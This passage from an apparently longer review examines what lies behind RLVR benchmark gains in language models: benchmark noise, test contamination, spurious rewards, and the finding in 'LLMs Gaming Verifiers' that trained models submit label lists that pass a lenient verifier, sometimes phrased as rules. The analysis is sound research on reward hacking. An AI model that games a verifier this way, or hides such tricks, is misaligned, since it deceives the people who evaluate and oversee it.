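Training on mathematics raised the average score in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered the average elsewhere by 1.8 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over from mathematics to programming and from knowledge questions to mathematics, but not from mathematics or programming to knowledge questions.

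The separate scores are less consistent. Training on programming more than doubled the score on BigCodeBench but lowered the score on HumanEval, which also tests programming, by 12 points. The losses on knowledge questions come mainly from FinBench and MedQA, and all three models did worse on both, including the one trained on knowledge questions. A side effect of further training on any subject would explain these losses better than a failure to transfer between subjects.

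The knowledge model's results come closest to what a shortcut would produce. Its average reward rose by 71% during training, far more than in the other two runs, while its average on knowledge benchmarks fell. But the verifier for these questions compares the answer with a reference text, so the model may just have learned to phrase its answers like the references. Scoring the same answers with a verifier less sensitive to wording would show how much of the gain came from phrasing.

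Hu and colleagues attribute transfer between subjects to similarity in reasoning. They had a language model label the steps in solutions to 1,470 tasks, for instance as planning or checking, and measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects. Mathematics and programming were closest, with a divergence of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge. But this measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge would help with mathematics but not the reverse.

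Answer format can also affect scores. When the researchers trained a Llama model on mathematics, its score on MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems. It probably learned to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

Hu and colleagues also trained the model on mathematics for two epochs and tested it every 100 steps. The changes from the untrained model, in percentage points, were as follows.

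| Training step | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| 300 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
| 600 (one epoch) | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| 900 | +4.9 | −1.1 |
| 1,200 (two epochs) | +4.7 | −1.5 |

Longer training coincided with larger losses elsewhere, though they stayed small. Repetition can't have caused most of the loss, because about 60% of it came in the first epoch, when every question was new.

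The size of these changes is less certain than their direction. After one epoch, the model in this run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, while the model in the main experiment scored 87.1% after the same amount of mathematics training. But the model in this run did better on harder competition problems from AMC 2023, scoring 77.5% against 68.8%. These gaps seem more likely to come from a difference in how the two models were tested than from a difference in skill. If so, checkpoints of the same run can still be compared fairly with each other, but not reliably with the untrained model.

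### Gains of two or three problems

Many claims about reinforcement learning in mathematics rest on even smaller tests. AIME 2024, a popular competition benchmark, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested published models under uniform conditions and averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. Without further training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Two runs of this model would therefore differ by more than 6.8 points about a third of the time. Running a model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

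Most models that developers had trained from this one with reinforcement learning showed no significant improvement. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Training from base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, gave clearer results. For example, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for its base model.

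Hochlehnert and colleagues compared scores on AIME 2024 and the newer AIME 2025 to look for overfitting. LIMR, another model trained by reinforcement learning, beat its base model by 10 points on the 2024 problems but scored 0.9 points below it on the 2025 problems. Developers may have chosen methods and checkpoints that happened to do well on the older test, and contamination could have a similar effect. But a 10-point gain is only three problems, and averaging ten runs doesn't make the set of problems larger. The base model also solved fewer than three of the 2025 problems on average, so a modest improvement might not show.

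Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning improved on both years' problems, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalizes better than reinforcement learning. But the stronger model's solutions gave SFT an advantage, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in training data. SFT hurt performance on MATH in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the two results together show how much SFT depends on its data.

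DeepScaleR, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, gained about 8 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests. In a separate comparison from the same study, its first-try gains were 9.0 points on the 2024 test and 4.4 on the 2025 test. With ten tries per problem, those gains shrank to 0.2 and 2.2 points, so much of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the original model could already solve within ten tries.

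## Similar gains with other causes: a lenient verifier and memorised test questions

A model can score higher without learning the intended skill, even when the training questions contain no regularity to exploit. The verifier may accept answers that don't do what the question asks, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Both cases can look like a shortcut from the scores alone, but they need different fixes.

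### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and the direction each train travels. The model must write a logical rule that explains the directions. The paper's smallest example has two trains.

| Train | Colour of its car | Direction |
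|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | east |
| train1 | blue | west |

One correct answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which only repeats the labels in the puzzle and can't predict the direction of a third train. The usual verifier accepts both because it checks whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. It doesn't compare the answer with a reference solution because the same rule can be written in many ways.

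To catch the lists, Helff and colleagues rename the objects and check the same answer again. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, because the renamed puzzle has the same structure as the original. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, while the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars refers to trains only through their properties, so it still classifies t1 as eastbound and t2 as westbound. The list fails because it has no entry for t1 or t2.

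The test can miss an answer that lists descriptions of the trains instead of their names. Suppose three trains go east, one with a red car, one with a very long car and one with an open roof. A model could answer that a train goes east if it has any of these features. If no westbound train has any of them, the answer still passes when the trains are renamed, although it may only describe each eastbound train separately. Trying such answers on new trains would expose many of them.

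The lists result from a flaw in the verifier, not from any regularity in the dataset. Every puzzle states its labels, so a model could still copy them if the puzzles were more varied. Exploiting this flaw is reward hacking in the narrow sense common in writing on RLVR.

### More lists on harder puzzles

Helff and colleagues tested 16 model configurations on 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table shows some of the results. Adding the lists to the real rules gives the score that the usual verifier would have produced.

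| Model | Real rules, hardest tier | Score with the usual verifier, hardest tier | Lists, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 68% | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 5% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 0 |

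With the usual verifier, GPT-5 nano would have beaten GPT-5 by about 26 points on the hardest puzzles, although it found a real rule for only 3% of them.

None of the eight models without RLVR produced a list, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The division is less clear than that, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR also produced no lists. Three of the eight models without RLVR also wrote valid logic in only about half of their answers, so they had fewer chances to produce a list that the verifier would accept.

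Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 lists on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced most of them, but the other models still produced roughly 4 on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones.

GPT-5 mini produced 0, 32 and 84 lists at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The number of real rules rose by more, from about 550 to 680 and then to 800. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of the extra computation to exploit the verifier. When it failed to find a real rule, it submitted a list in none of roughly 450 cases at low effort, about 10% of cases at medium effort and about 40% at high effort.

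In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which the model listed by name. This is a list of cars phrased as a rule. Helff and colleagues worry that training might encourage models to hide such tricks, but GPT-5 may have used this phrasing only because the puzzle asks for a rule.

### The same training with two verifiers

The comparison between models can't show what caused the lists, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. One run used the usual verifier and the other the check with renamed objects. The highest possible reward was 10.

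In the run with the usual verifier, the model's rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the reward from the usual verifier kept climbing while the reward under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the usual verifier caused the lists, although there was just one run of each kind.

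The length of training clearly mattered here, since there was no gap at step 200. The released OLMo models also suggest this. OLMo-3 32B produced no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training in the same setup, produced 13. But the later model also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles (81% instead of 99%), so the lists weren't the only change.

All of this evidence comes from one set of train puzzles, and Helff and colleagues could see only the GPT-5 models' answers, not their reasoning or training. GPT-5 mini may have learned to write lists from a lenient verifier, or it may write them for some other reason when it is stuck.

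Only some faults in a verifier lead to this result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes random errors from those that a model can learn to trigger. It describes an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a similar error was rewarded only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the advantage over ordinary answers was too small. In another study, incomplete tests for computer programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. A fault is harmful only if the model can find it and it earns more reward than the correct method, which is also the condition for a shortcut to spread in the toy model.

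### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even a reward unrelated to the answer can raise a model's score almost as much as a correct reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
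| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers.

GRPO compares the responses within a group, so if most of the answers rewarded by the coin toss are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. The advantages cancel out on average, so the coin toss doesn't work just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right.

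Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a reward stops raising the probability once it has grown by more than 20%, and a penalty stops lowering it once it has shrunk by more than 20%. Beyond either limit, only updates that reverse the change take effect, so random rewards tend to move the probability back towards its starting value.

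An example in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 85% cannot cross its upper limit, which would be 102%, so the downward pull never applies. The upward pull does apply if the probability falls below 68%. A token at 50% can cross both its limits, at 40% and 60%, so it gets no such advantage. Random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies.

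In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of these habits is writing Python code in the chain of thought, although the model has no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of responses contained code. Earlier work had found that RLVR shifts a model towards its more successful reasoning patterns, but here the reward contained no information about which patterns were successful.

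Shao and colleagues produced much of the gain without any training. When they made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which helps explain why the effect depends on the model.

Without the clipping rule, random rewards no longer produced a consistent improvement, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. But more code can't fully explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as it had from the original reward for wrong answers.

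The gains were much smaller on problems written after the models' training data ended. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, the rewards that didn't use the right answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, at most little more than one problem out of 30. A reward for right answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025.

### Completing test problems from memory

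Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that the Qwen models' earlier training data had included test questions or their answers. They gave models the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which they could.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
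| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0 | 0 |

In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B saw only the first 40% of a problem, "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". It correctly completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the right answer, 7. The opening words are not enough to work out the rest of the question. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama, but it answered only 2.0% correctly on the newer LiveMathBench.

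This is strong evidence that the model was trained on many of the MATH-500 problems. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the model's developers mention possible contamination in their own report because the training and validation problems of MATH are so similar.

If the model already knew the answers, its low score before training needs an explanation. Wu and colleagues found that the score was low partly because of the chat template, the markers that developers put around a user's question. Before reinforcement learning, the model had never learned to use the template and was much less accurate with it than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without the template. Sarangi and Salam's list questions raised the same difficulty.

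To test the rewards on problems the model could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called RandomCalculation, which generates arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals, so the model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. They therefore gave partial credit according to

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

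where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,585.5 earns about 0.75. An answer of 8,500 is off by 1% and earns about 0.495.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems that faded on the ten-step ones. They attribute the small gains to learning the answer format. When they reversed the reward, so that accurate answers earned less, performance collapsed.

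They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500, and that strong mathematical ability can't explain them. The second conclusion goes too far. RandomCalculation is new, but unlike MATH-500 it also consists of long calculations with no problem to interpret. Random rewards might bring out a habit that helps with competition problems but not with long decimals. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better comparison.

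Wu and colleagues' explanation is also compatible with clipping. If clipping strengthens whatever the model is already likely to do, it can strengthen a memorised answer as well as a habit of writing code.

### The layers that may trigger recall

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They began with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text:

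$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $Y$ is an answer with $T$ tokens and $X$ is the question. If the model gives each token of an answer a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. When Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the right answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the question and answer together rose. In Llama, both rose. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen was becoming worse at predicting language in general but better at retrieving stored answers.

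They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one. When they reset part of these layers to the weights from before reinforcement learning, accuracy on the questions they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Accuracy stayed at 70% on the corresponding questions from LiveMathBench.

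The weak point is how Yan and colleagues identified leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, which would also include questions that it got right by learning the format. MinervaMath is a particular problem, because Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its questions in Wu and colleagues' test, about as few as on LiveMathBench. Yet resetting the layers did more damage on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. These layers may therefore do something more general than recall test questions. Yan and colleagues also report that, in this experiment, the model got 78% of the MATH-500 questions they counted as leaked right even before reinforcement learning.

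They also tried a more selective intervention, which weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector found signs of leakage in the model's activity. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer correctly, 79 triggered the detector, and 19 of these answers became wrong. This is good evidence that about 15% of the new correct answers on MATH-500 depended on these neurons. No questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench triggered the detector, so those scores stayed the same. The unchanged scores don't show that the neurons are unimportant on clean questions, because the neurons were never weakened there.

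### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Memorised answers can't account for the results of Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, because the test problems were newly generated school arithmetic. The team took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

An early version learned almost nothing, even when it was rewarded for correct answers. For the version from the end of pre-training, the main phase of learning from text, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. The developers then used more carefully selected and task-focused data in a phase called mid-training. For a version from shortly after this phase began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from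 13.5%.

The runs behind this average differed widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Results also varied between saved versions of the model from mid-training. Random rewards raised the average score by more than 10 points for only 3 of the 12 versions tested, and lowered it by 11.8 points for one.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes the gains to the model's strength. It argues that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. Mao and colleagues also tested this explanation, by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same two sets of responses with the same random rewards. One version was from the end of pre-training and the other from the start of mid-training. The later version gained 4.5 points on one set, against 0.6 for the earlier version, and 13.7 on the other, against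 2.9. The quality of the responses can't explain this difference, so something about the later model must have made it more responsive.

In another experiment, they replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The training text contained no mathematics problems, so the model can't have learned to solve them from it or exploited a regularity in the questions. However, the best of 32 runs overstates the typical result, and choosing that run requires the test answers.

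### Memory, format or latent ability

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question. The three main candidate explanations are that training helps the model recall memorised answers, teaches it to present answers properly, or brings out an ability it rarely used before.

The cause of the gains probably depends on the test. Qwen had clearly seen many of the MATH-500 problems, so recall probably explains some of the gain there. But adding an opening sentence about Python raised the score, and the chat template also affected it, so the model's starting score was well below what it could achieve with a better prompt. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this gain to format or latent ability because the questions were new.

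Format and latent ability are hard to separate because a good format can help a model reason. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their OLMo models may have learned only a more reliable way to produce answers they could already reach. They suggest measuring pass@k and checking whether the model gives consistent answers to equivalent questions. It would also help to score answers regardless of format and to give the untrained model the best available prompt.

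The dispute affects many other results. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The 20-epoch run on MATH and the experiment with a single training problem both trained Qwen2.5-Math on familiar benchmarks. Contamination makes an absolute gain on MATH-500 much harder to interpret, though it doesn't invalidate comparisons between two points in the same run.

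### Three tests for three causes

Experimenters can distinguish a lenient verifier, memorised test questions and a statistical regularity by changing one part of the test at a time. The table shows how each change should affect a high score that has only one of these causes.

| Cause | Stricter verifier, same answers | New questions from the same template | Questions without the regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
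| Lenient verifier | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Memorised test questions | Stays high | Falls | Falls if the questions are new |
| Statistical regularity | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |

Changing the verifier is the easiest test, because it can use answers the model has already given. Helff and colleagues only had to rename the trains. The other two tests require the model to answer new questions. New stories from HiToM's generator would show whether the model had memorised answers, but not whether it relied on the rule about who leaves first. Stories in which a character watches through a window after leaving would show whether it relied on the rule, but its score would also fall on these if it had memorised the original stories, so it helps to try new stories from the ordinary template first.

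These tests show why a score is high, but not whether reinforcement learning raised it. Finding that out requires a second training run that differs only in the suspected cause. Helff and colleagues did this by changing the verifier. Memorised questions are harder to remove because the model learned them during its original training. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a run with spurious rewards as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The 7.7-point difference may have depended on the rewards being correct.

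A model that has only learned to present its answers properly would pass all three tests in the table, because its answers are correct, even on new questions, and don't depend on a regularity in the training data.
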